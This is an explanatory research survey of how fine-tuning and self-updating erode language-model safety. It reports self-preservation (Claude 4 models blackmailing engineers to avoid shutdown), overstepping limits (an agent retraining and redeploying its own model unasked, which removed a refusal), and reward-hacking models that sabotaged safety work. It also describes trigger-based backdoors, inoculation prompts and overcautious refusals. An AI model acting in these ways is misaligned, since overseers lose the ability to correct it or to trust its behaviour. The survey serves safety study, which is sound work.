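Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful answer, and the original model gave them scores of 4 and 1, which means a 95% chance of refusing. Partway through the customer's training, the scores are 2.5 and 2, and the chance of refusing has fallen to 62%. The penalty is then α(1.5² + 1²) = 3.25α, and the next training step will move the scores back towards 4 and 1 unless the customer's data has a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

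Ordinary replay would train the model only on the text of the refusal. The stored scores carry more information about the original model because they also record how likely every other answer was. Alssum and colleagues also tested SafeInstr, which mixes in plain safety examples. On poisoned data, its attack success rates were 5.8% in mathematics, 6.4% on reviews and 7.2% in coding. The comparison suggests that replay provides most of the protection and that the stored scores usefully improve it on two of the three tasks.

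The original model is a reference only on the stored requests, so the customer's training can still change the answers to mathematics problems, which is what the customer is paying for. Honesty is also unprotected unless some of the stored examples involve it. Buzzega and colleagues collected their stored outputs at many points during training, so their reference is a mixture of past versions, while Alssum and colleagues took all of theirs from one fixed model. As with the KL limits in the first section, a fixed reference should be safer when a company updates the same model many times.

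DER needs very few examples. Cutting the stored requests from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate on poisoned mathematics data only from 2.3% to 3.5%. But the protected model also refused more requests that it should have answered. After the poisoned mathematics training, it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that look harmful, such as innocent questions containing alarming words. The rate was 3.0% with LwF and 1.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, which left a model that refused almost nothing.

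### The pull of pretraining

It isn't obvious why fine-tuning on harmless data should make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Random changes to the weights would seldom do much damage to refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. Fine-tuning must somehow move the weights in the particular directions that affect refusals.

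One proposed explanation is elasticity, a tendency for a fine-tuned model to return to its behaviour from before safety training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to two springs joined end to end, a stiff one for the huge body of text used in pretraining and a soft one for the much smaller set of safety examples. When someone pulls on the pair, the soft spring stretches much further. In their formula, the force on each dataset *i* is

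*F* ∝ |*Dᵢ*| · ΔKL*ᵢ*

where |*Dᵢ*| is the size of the dataset and ΔKL*ᵢ* is how far the model's outputs have moved away from it. The force is the same for both datasets, so if there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as safety data, a disturbance moves the model about 10,000 times as far from the safety data.

Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised model that fits all the datasets together. Real training uses them one after another, so the proof only gives a reason to expect the effect. They also trained small models on up to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster. Larger models, and models with more pretraining, also lost safety faster at first.

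Those experiments used unsafe answers, which teach the opposite of the safety training, so they don't show that harmless data has the same effect. Guo and colleagues found a different pattern with harmless data, where a large amount of safety training gave some protection. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, a Llama model with 256 extra safety examples gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of harmful requests, compared with 59.6% for one with about 10,000.

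### Choosing which examples to learn from

Elasticity describes the model as a whole. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked whether some training examples pull it back more than others. They measured the size of the gradient for each of the 15,000 examples in Dolly. A large gradient usually means the model's own answer would have differed greatly from the one in the training data. They then fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways.

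| Examples used | Attack success, Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Llama's KL from its pretrained version | Llama's KL from its safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% | – | – |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Gradients nearest the median | 5.8% | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients weakened refusals the most and left the model closest to its pretrained version. Qwen showed the same pattern with smaller differences. This fits the elasticity account, but the direct evidence for a pull back towards the pretrained weights is modest. In parts of the final layer, updates from examples with larger gradients pointed slightly more towards those weights, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. The middle layers showed no such relationship.

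The damaging examples were quite ordinary, often classification tasks or short factual questions. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group. A chat model tends to give long explanations, so training it to reply with a word or two requires a large change. A company that screened the data for dangerous content would have no reason to remove these examples.

Bach and colleagues' remedy is to train on only a fifth of each batch. The method first computes the loss on every example and discards about a third of them, those with unusually high or low losses. It then computes the gradient for each remaining example and keeps those whose gradients are closest to the median. It stores no safety data, but the extra calculations increase the computation required by 51%.

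They tested the method by fine-tuning three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. These are the average attack success rates across the four stages:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty for moving away from the safety-trained model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
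| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA, which keeps each task's weight changes in separate directions | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Gradients nearest the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The KL penalty failed even though it used the safety-trained model as its reference, as DER does. Unlike DER, it used no safety data, so it compared the two models only on the new tasks. A model can stay close to its reference on reading comprehension while responding very differently to requests for malware.

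Sample selection reduces the damage without removing it, and some of the benefit may come from changing the model less. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, but lowered scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Capping the size of every gradient only reduced Qwen2.5's rate from 36.7% to 31.2%, so the choice of examples also matters. Guo and colleagues selected examples by gradient direction instead of size, using the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful training data. After training on these, Llama-3.1-8B still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples.

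### Whether this is ordinary forgetting

If forgetting means that training on something new makes an earlier behaviour disappear, then lost refusals are forgetting by definition. The success of DER adds little evidence that forgetting is the cause, because training on refusals makes a model refuse more, whatever weakened its refusals. DER also worked on poisoned data, where the customer's examples taught the model to comply, and Alssum and colleagues say that more than forgetting is involved there.

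A stronger claim is that fine-tuning erases the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues tested this by fitting probes, the simple formulas described earlier, that separated harmful requests from harmless ones using each original model's internal activity. They then applied these probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions at two points: the end of the user's request and the last formatting token before the answer begins.

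At the end of the request, the probes worked as well on all 138 fine-tuned models as on the originals, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, however, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the other models. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and the ones that a model went on to answer had moved furthest.

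One request asked for instructions on robbing a bank. On a scale where 0 is a typical harmless request and 1 a typical harmful one, the request scored 1.02 in the original Llama-3.1-8B just before the answer. The score fell to 0.52 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and the model began to explain how to plan the robbery. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the score was 1.01 and the model refused.

Probes can't show whether the network uses the information they detect. They were also less accurate on requests from other collections. On those requests, the gap in the models with weakened refusals shrank to 84% of its original size at the end of the request and to 46% just before the answer, so the contrast between the two positions held. The study didn't cover reinforcement learning or models with more than 32 billion weights.

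The repair experiments by Guo and colleagues support the same conclusion. Ten safety examples were enough to completely undo the damage from 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 undid the damage from 5,000. Starting every answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the share of unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training, without changing any weights. They also copied the final layer's activity from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next token, so copying it would restore the refusal whatever had gone wrong earlier in the network.

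None of this clearly separates refusals from other abilities, since work by Kotha and colleagues suggests that ordinary forgetting may often be a loss of access too. But refusals do seem unusual in how quickly they disappear. After 100 Alpaca examples, unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7% to 64%, while its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell only from 74% to 70%. The contrast was less sharp for Llama-3.1-8B, whose MMLU score fell from 69% to 55%. After 5,000 examples, Llama had plainly forgotten much more than how to refuse, since its MMLU score was down to 28% and guessing gives 25%.

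If the model still recognizes harmful requests and only the link between recognizing and refusing them has weakened, a few dozen examples may be enough to repair that link. A model that can no longer recognize harmful requests could need a lot of varied data.

### What a refusal rate measures

A refusal rate can't distinguish between those two conditions, so Cao and colleagues suggest that developers also report the reading from a frozen probe. The probe needs only the request, not the model's answer, so it can also rank fine-tuned versions of one model by how much their refusals have weakened. It can't rank different models, because the same reading corresponds to different amounts of compliance in each.

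An attack success rate can also fall without the model becoming more cautious. Qi and colleagues found that longer training on Alpaca didn't always produce more harmful answers, probably because the overtrained models had become worse at answering anything. The rate also depends heavily on how answers begin. An apology at the start of each answer can lower it a lot, but probably doesn't change the model's values.

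Refusing harmful requests is also only one of several values, and the others don't necessarily change with it. Bach and colleagues also tested their models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. For Qwen2.5-7B, elastic weight consolidation cut the attack success rate by more than half compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but the TruthfulQA scores were almost identical, at 38.1 and 38.2. Sample selection improved both measures. TruthfulQA is an imperfect test of honesty because it partly measures knowledge, but a developer who looked only at refusals would have missed this difference between elastic weight consolidation and sample selection.

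Even as a measure of refusals, the rate applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless three particular words followed them. On the standard test, 4.2% of its answers received the worst score, not far above the original model's 1.8%. With the three words added, 63.3% of its answers did.

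## Narrow training that changes a model's values elsewhere

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated conversations. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to or warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in answer to ordinary questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

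*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the loss of refusals. A model that has stopped refusing goes along with a harmful request, while an emergently misaligned model can suggest something harmful when a user asks how to make money quickly. Ordinary task tests can easily miss emergent misalignment. Code with a security hole usually still runs, so a model trained to write such code could pass a test of whether its programs work.

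### What the control groups isolated

A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, meaning how well it fit the values the developer intended. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the original model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% on a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

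Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so training on code, even insecure code, was not enough to cause it. The remaining difference was the apparent intention behind the answers, since an assistant looks malicious when it slips security holes into a stranger's program but not when a teacher asks for them.

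The measured misalignment rates should be interpreted with some caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the rate changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with different judges or thresholds. The rate also does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of preventing or reversing the effect. All of them worked on the standard questions. The researchers then added a cue that resembled the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

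| Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient | A fishing trip instead of a road trip (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% good chat answers | Python formatting | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 good chat answers | Python formatting | Near 0% | 0.41% |
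| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | Classroom wording | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing in good examples is a form of replay, which protected abilities and refusals well in earlier experiments, but here it mostly taught the model when to misbehave. GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code.

Training on good answers afterwards worked better, since it also greatly reduced misalignment when the cue was present. But the remaining misalignment would be hard to find. If each answer had an independent 0.41% chance of being misaligned, a tester who collected 100 answers with the right cue would see no misaligned ones about two times in three. A tester without the cue would be even less likely to find one.

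The last row complicates the original explanation. For GPT-4.1, a legitimate purpose in the requests seems to have limited the misbehaviour to similar requests rather than prevented it. GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour in the same test was only 0.3%.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that explains the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Training is then less likely to make the model malicious in general, and the developer removes the instruction before release. This also worked when the model was tested on the standard questions. But telling the inoculated model that it was "a direct, honest assistant" brought the misalignment back, while the same words did not make the original model misaligned.

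On-policy training, which reduced forgetting, also reduced misalignment in one experiment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt. When they tested it with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. Training on its own answers didn't help Qwen3-32B.

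Screening the training data for harmful content may not catch the problem either. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, 90 training examples gave answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, all in an unusual format. The other 3,000 examples were ordinary. The model usually behaved normally, but when a question asked for that format, it often identified itself as Hitler and gave misaligned answers to other questions.

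### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Nadaf compares two explanations for why narrow training has broad effects. The first is that the training examples are evidence about what kind of character writes such answers. The model shifts its general picture of the assistant towards that character, or persona, which affects its answers on every subject. The second is that the weights that help the model write insecure code also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

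Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the difference in the model's internal activity between the two readings was similar across four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad examples while blocking this pattern of activity. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern had no effect. When Nadaf added the pattern to the original model without fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

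This is good evidence that the model already had a reckless persona available and that fine-tuning drew it out. Blocking is not a convenient remedy, because the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow task. Three attempts to edit the persona out of the weights after training failed. Nadaf also found that a fixed amount of bad data spread across four subjects caused more broad misalignment than adding up the separate effects would predict. A system that learns from many kinds of work could receive bad examples spread across subjects in this way.

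The results come from one model, which didn't reproduce the original contrast between the control groups. It gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the educational version, the reverse of what the persona explanation predicts. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described the cause as contested.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

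Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can also pass between models through data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Such data is harder to spot than the insecure code in emergent misalignment, which a careful reader could find. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that broke the required format, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked about animals, the student also showed a stronger preference for owls. Computer code and written reasoning could carry traits too.

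The effect was strongest when teacher and student began as the same model. To see why, suppose learning to like owls raised two of the teacher's weights by 0.2 and 0.1. On a certain list of numbers, each unit added to the first weight raises an output score by 1, and each unit added to the second raises it by 3. The teacher's score is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5 higher than the original model's.

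The student starts with the original weights and learns to copy the teacher's score. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves its weights by 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 3) = (0.05, 0.15). To see whether this move goes the teacher's way, multiply the two changes for each weight and add the results:

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.025

The total is positive, so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction, even though the data contained only numbers. For a small step of this kind, the total equals the step size times the square of the gap in scores, so it can't be negative. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. If the student had started as a different model, the same weights would have different functions, and there would be no reason to expect copying the numbers to pass on the preference for owls.

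The theorem doesn't predict how strong the effect will be, or rule it out between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the effect in Pythia models with 160 million weights. They varied each network's initial random weights and the order of its original training data, then counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

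| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (copies of the same trained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some preference passed even between Pythia and OLMo, two different model families, so a shared starting model helps greatly but is not necessary.

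### Learning from one's own outputs

A system that learns from its own outputs meets the condition for the strongest transfer, because its teacher is an earlier version of the same model. If one version develops a bad tendency and the developer trains the next on its answers, the tendency may carry over even if the developer removes every answer that shows it. OpenAI could search its training data for goblins, but a search can't find a liking for owls in a list of numbers generated by a model that has it.

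The same risk applies to self-distillation, in which a better-informed copy of a model guides the original. Tang and colleagues tested a similar setup, in which the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied a probability for every possible next token. The student picked up the teacher's animal preferences with less training than number lists required, even though the researchers had screened the text for animal words. Leaving the probabilities of animal names out of the training sharply reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

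In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, fine-tuned on number lists from the generation before. When asked questions about choosing an animal, the original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers, while the first teacher mentioned them in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth.

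When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still showed a shift towards the teacher's. As with conditional misalignment, testing the model's answers without the training context would have missed the change. The three lineages were not typical, because the researchers chose two of them for teachers that produced many usable number lists. In another lineage, few of the teacher's outputs passed the filter and the preference disappeared.

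Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether repeatedly training a model on its own outputs strengthens traits such as flattery, superstition or contempt for people. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly faded or stayed level. Of 270 trials with generated documents, only 12 showed a clear increase. Growth was also sensitive to small changes in the data. In one chat experiment, adding two examples to the initial 24 turned an increase in superstition into a decline.

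The result changed when training continued from the latest weights, as it would in a system that keeps updating itself. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. In each round, the favoured answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Superstitious optimism and a mystical tone grew over successive rounds, in some runs to an extreme. A penalty for moving away from each round's starting checkpoint didn't stop this, much as the step-by-step KL limit failed in the earlier refusal example. The traits mostly didn't grow when each round restarted from the original model.

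This setup assumes that users always prefer the newer answers, which is unlikely once a trait becomes irritating. But the comparison gives developers a practical option, which is to collect new data and periodically retrain from an older checkpoint instead of building each update on the last one.

### What has appeared in ordinary development

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately planted a trait or chose data they expected to cause harm. In the final stage of training, the models were often trained only on this narrow data, whereas a commercial update contains many kinds. No developer seems to have publicly traced a broad turn towards malice in a released product to a routine update, or shown that subliminal learning changed a product's values.

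The case closest to ordinary training is a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the researchers taught models about ways to cheat on tasks, then trained them by reinforcement learning in settings where cheating was possible. The models learned to cheat and, at about the same point, began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. The reinforcement learning resembled Anthropic's production training, except that the researchers had deliberately taught the models about cheating beforehand.

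Milder, unplanned changes have also appeared, such as ChatGPT's goblins. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes another from the development of Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification of vague requests. Each training example was reasonable, but there were so many that the model began asking for clarification even for "What is 1+1?"

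Bad behaviour in a product can also have causes other than the spread of narrow training. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether other parts of the training had generalised badly, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which was almost entirely chat and hardly covered situations where the model could use tools. They believe that in those situations Claude fell back on what it had learned from the internet about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

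### Training meant to make values last

Good examples may be able to strengthen a model's general character if bad ones can change it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, added a stage between a model's original training and its alignment fine-tuning, which teaches it to behave as intended. In the added stage, they trained the model on generated documents that discuss its intended values and the reasons for them.

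Training a model on documents that explain a set of preferences can change what it learns from later examples of those preferences. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on documents that explained preferences for certain cheeses as support for affordable goods, and another on documents that explained the same preferences as support for American culture. They then trained both models on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first model favoured cheaper options in subjects such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

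In the main test, a model managing a company's email discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this by causing harm, such as leaking secrets. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. The values from the documents still influenced the model's behavior after alignment fine-tuning, but that stage was designed to reinforce them. The post includes no test of how much of this influence remains after later training on something else.

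Other experiments do test this, with mixed results:

- Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of its intended values, and stories about well-behaved AIs. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The improvements from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, during which a comparison model also became better aligned.
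- OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an experiment with about 230,000 documents on a model the size of o4-mini. Some versions read about AIs behaving well and others about AIs behaving badly. After training on reasoning tasks, the difference between them had mostly disappeared in realistic tests.
- Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught Llama 3.1 8B compassion for animals. A model trained on documents scored 76.8% on their test, compared with 40.4% for one trained on question-and-answer examples. After 2,500 unrelated training examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, no longer a significant difference.

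The animal experiment most resembles ordinary updating because nothing in the later data opposed the value, yet most of the advantage soon disappeared. The comparison between documents and questions is less clear because the document-trained model saw about 27 times as much relevant text. Anthropic's better result may be partly due to later training that continued to support the same values, but the models and documents also differed.

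Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, this model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. When the added conversations were only about health, behaviour still improved on other subjects, which is roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment.

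The reward seems to have caused the gains, because the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement. As a side effect, refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how well the model resisted harmful training by fine-tuning it to give bad medical advice. Its score fell by 0.08 on a general misalignment test, compared with 0.36 for another model, and by 0.07 on questions about its goals and behaviour, compared with 0.46. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so the protection could have come from a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind, as they acknowledge. They didn't test a long series of harmless updates, which is the more likely threat to a product that keeps learning.

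### Repeating character training before each release

If a model's values fade, its developer can teach them again. Safety training now usually comes near the end of development, so little can undo it before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that learning after release removes it. The essay suggests a little character training before each redeployment, which would restore some of that advantage, but it does not test the idea.

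The animal results strengthen the case for repetition, since a few thousand unrelated examples removed most of the benefit. They also suggest that the right interval between sessions depends on how much the model has learned since the last one, not on the number of days. But Dubiński and colleagues' results show how such a routine could give false reassurance, because a session of training on good chat answers might correct a model's behaviour in ordinary conversation while leaving some misbehaviour in the kind of work it had just been learning from. The check after each session should therefore include, for a coding model, coding tasks that test for honesty and harm.

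Repetition could also strengthen unwanted habits that the character training itself teaches. A dataset that makes a model ask slightly too many clarifying questions might do little harm if used once, but daily updates would reinforce the habit hundreds of times a year. Google DeepMind addresses this by having a language model look for recurring patterns across batches of examples, then count how often each one appears in the whole dataset. This can expose a habit before training, even when every example looks fine by itself.

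The choice of training examples also affects whether later tests remain useful. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like the ones in their tests. Examples of good behaviour alone reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%, while answers that also explained the ethical reasons reduced them to about 3%. They got a similar result from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, and that model also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas that resemble the test can improve the test score without a matching improvement elsewhere. A developer who repeats character training before every release should therefore use examples that differ substantially from the test questions used to decide whether to release the model.

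## Agents that rewrite their own notes or retrain their own model

In the cases so far, a developer or researcher decided when to train a model and what to train it on. An AI agent, which works through a task by running commands and editing files, can sometimes make those decisions itself. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) separates changes to an agent's assets, such as its memory and skills, from changes to the surrounding software and to the model's parameters. Memories and skills are usually text files, so a person can directly read the lessons stored there, but not those stored in the parameters.

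### A software fix that replaced the model

In September 2026, the security company Irregular published an experiment in which an agent retrained its own model without being told to. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a setup that a business might run on its own computers, built on a single model whose weights anyone can download. One copy of the model powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent maintained. Both copies loaded from the same checkpoint.

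The application turned plain-language requests, such as adding a column to a table, into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented. At first it scored 0% on the test queries. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training software and the tools to deploy a new model. It traced the errors to the model it shared with the application, fine-tuned that model and replaced it. Future instances of the agent would also run on the new weights.

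An engineer might well have made the same choice, since the instruction left the method open and fine-tuning is an ordinary way to improve a model at a task. Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

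That limit may not last, because agents are quickly getting better at this work. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) tracks scores on PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI system can improve an open-weights model. The best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026 and 44.7% in August. Part of the last increase came from Locus, a system built around the model Opus 5. Without Locus, Opus 5 scored 34.1%. Agents in the benchmark are told to train the model, so the scores measure ability and not how often an agent would retrain a model unprompted.

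The training in Irregular's experiments also had effects that nobody had asked for. The updated model could memorize sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. Training by the agent removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model.

The lost refusal is unsurprising, since fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken refusals. The retained information is harder to deal with, because deleting the original file doesn't remove it from the weights. Testing the model on kelp queries would reveal neither problem, since it could still translate every query correctly.

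Irregular points out that training a model and deploying one can each be legitimate engineering, but together they make a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. It recommends controls on both whether an agent may modify the model at all and how someone evaluates and approves the result. The first control is stronger because the full effects of training are hard to determine, so even a careful evaluation may miss some.

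The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real companies. Its agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the deployment path, and a company could prevent the whole sequence by withholding any one of them.

### Agents built to edit their own weights

Some researchers deliberately give agents this power. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent carries out tasks in an environment by "day" and works on itself by "night". At night it reads a record of practice tasks it has just attempted. It can then propose changes to its weights and compare several candidates with the previous night's version, using the same tasks and random seeds. The night ends with either an edit or no change. The agent gets no guidance from a stronger model, and the only outside signal is whether it completed a task.

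The comparison should stop most edits that make the agent worse at its work, but it measures nothing else. An edit that raised the completion rate by making the agent less careful would pass. So would a long series of edits that each slightly weakened its honesty, because the reference changes every night.

For now, this kind of self-editing seems to require a fairly large model. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) tests models on editing themselves and on repairing a damaged copy of themselves, and describes the ability as appearing only in large models.

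### Harmless notes that make an agent less cautious

An agent that only keeps notes leaves its weights alone, but it can still become less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this with seven models. After each task, the agent condensed what it had done into a short note and added it to a memory *M*. For a new task *x*, it retrieved the relevant notes *M*(*x*) and produced

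*y* = π_θ([*x*; *M*(*x*)])

where π_θ is the model with weights θ, and the square brackets mean that the notes go into the input along with the task. The weights never change, so any difference in behaviour comes from the notes.

The agents built their memories entirely from harmless tasks, such as browsing websites or doing household chores in a simulation. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks and measured the attack success rate, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the rates before and after the agents received a fixed memory, in percent:

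| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
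| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, though some of the rises on Agent-SafetyBench were small. When the agents kept adding notes as they worked, the rate climbed sharply at first and then stayed high. No model returned to its original level, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, to find out why. The notes recorded how to finish a task but rarely when to stop, and most had encouraged the agent to act. Some described actions that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something in a house. Others gave generic steps, such as opening a container and placing an object inside.

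In the remaining cases, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. These made up 5% of GPT-4o's cases on BrowserART but 38.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's in the household tests. An agent that previously failed a harmful task because of a formatting error had tried to do it, so part of the rise in the table comes from greater competence and doesn't show that the agents became less cautious.

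Longer inputs can also make models less reliable, so the researchers replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. With GPT-4o on BrowserART, the attack success rate was 37% without notes, 51% with notes that accumulated during use, and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the notes caused the increase, and an operator can probably undo most of it by deleting them.

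The agent became less safe when it retrieved more of its notes for each task. Reviewing the notes one at a time wouldn't have revealed this, because each was harmless. To catch it, a tester would have to give the agent harmful tasks with its memory loaded.

Real agents also receive harmful requests, so the researchers added experience from 50 of them. When the memory contained only successful attempts at these tasks, the attack success rate kept rising. Notes that recorded refusals kept the rate much lower, even when the memory also contained successful attempts, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. Dark experience replay had a similar drawback when it protected refusals in the model's weights.

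### Scoring edits to skill files

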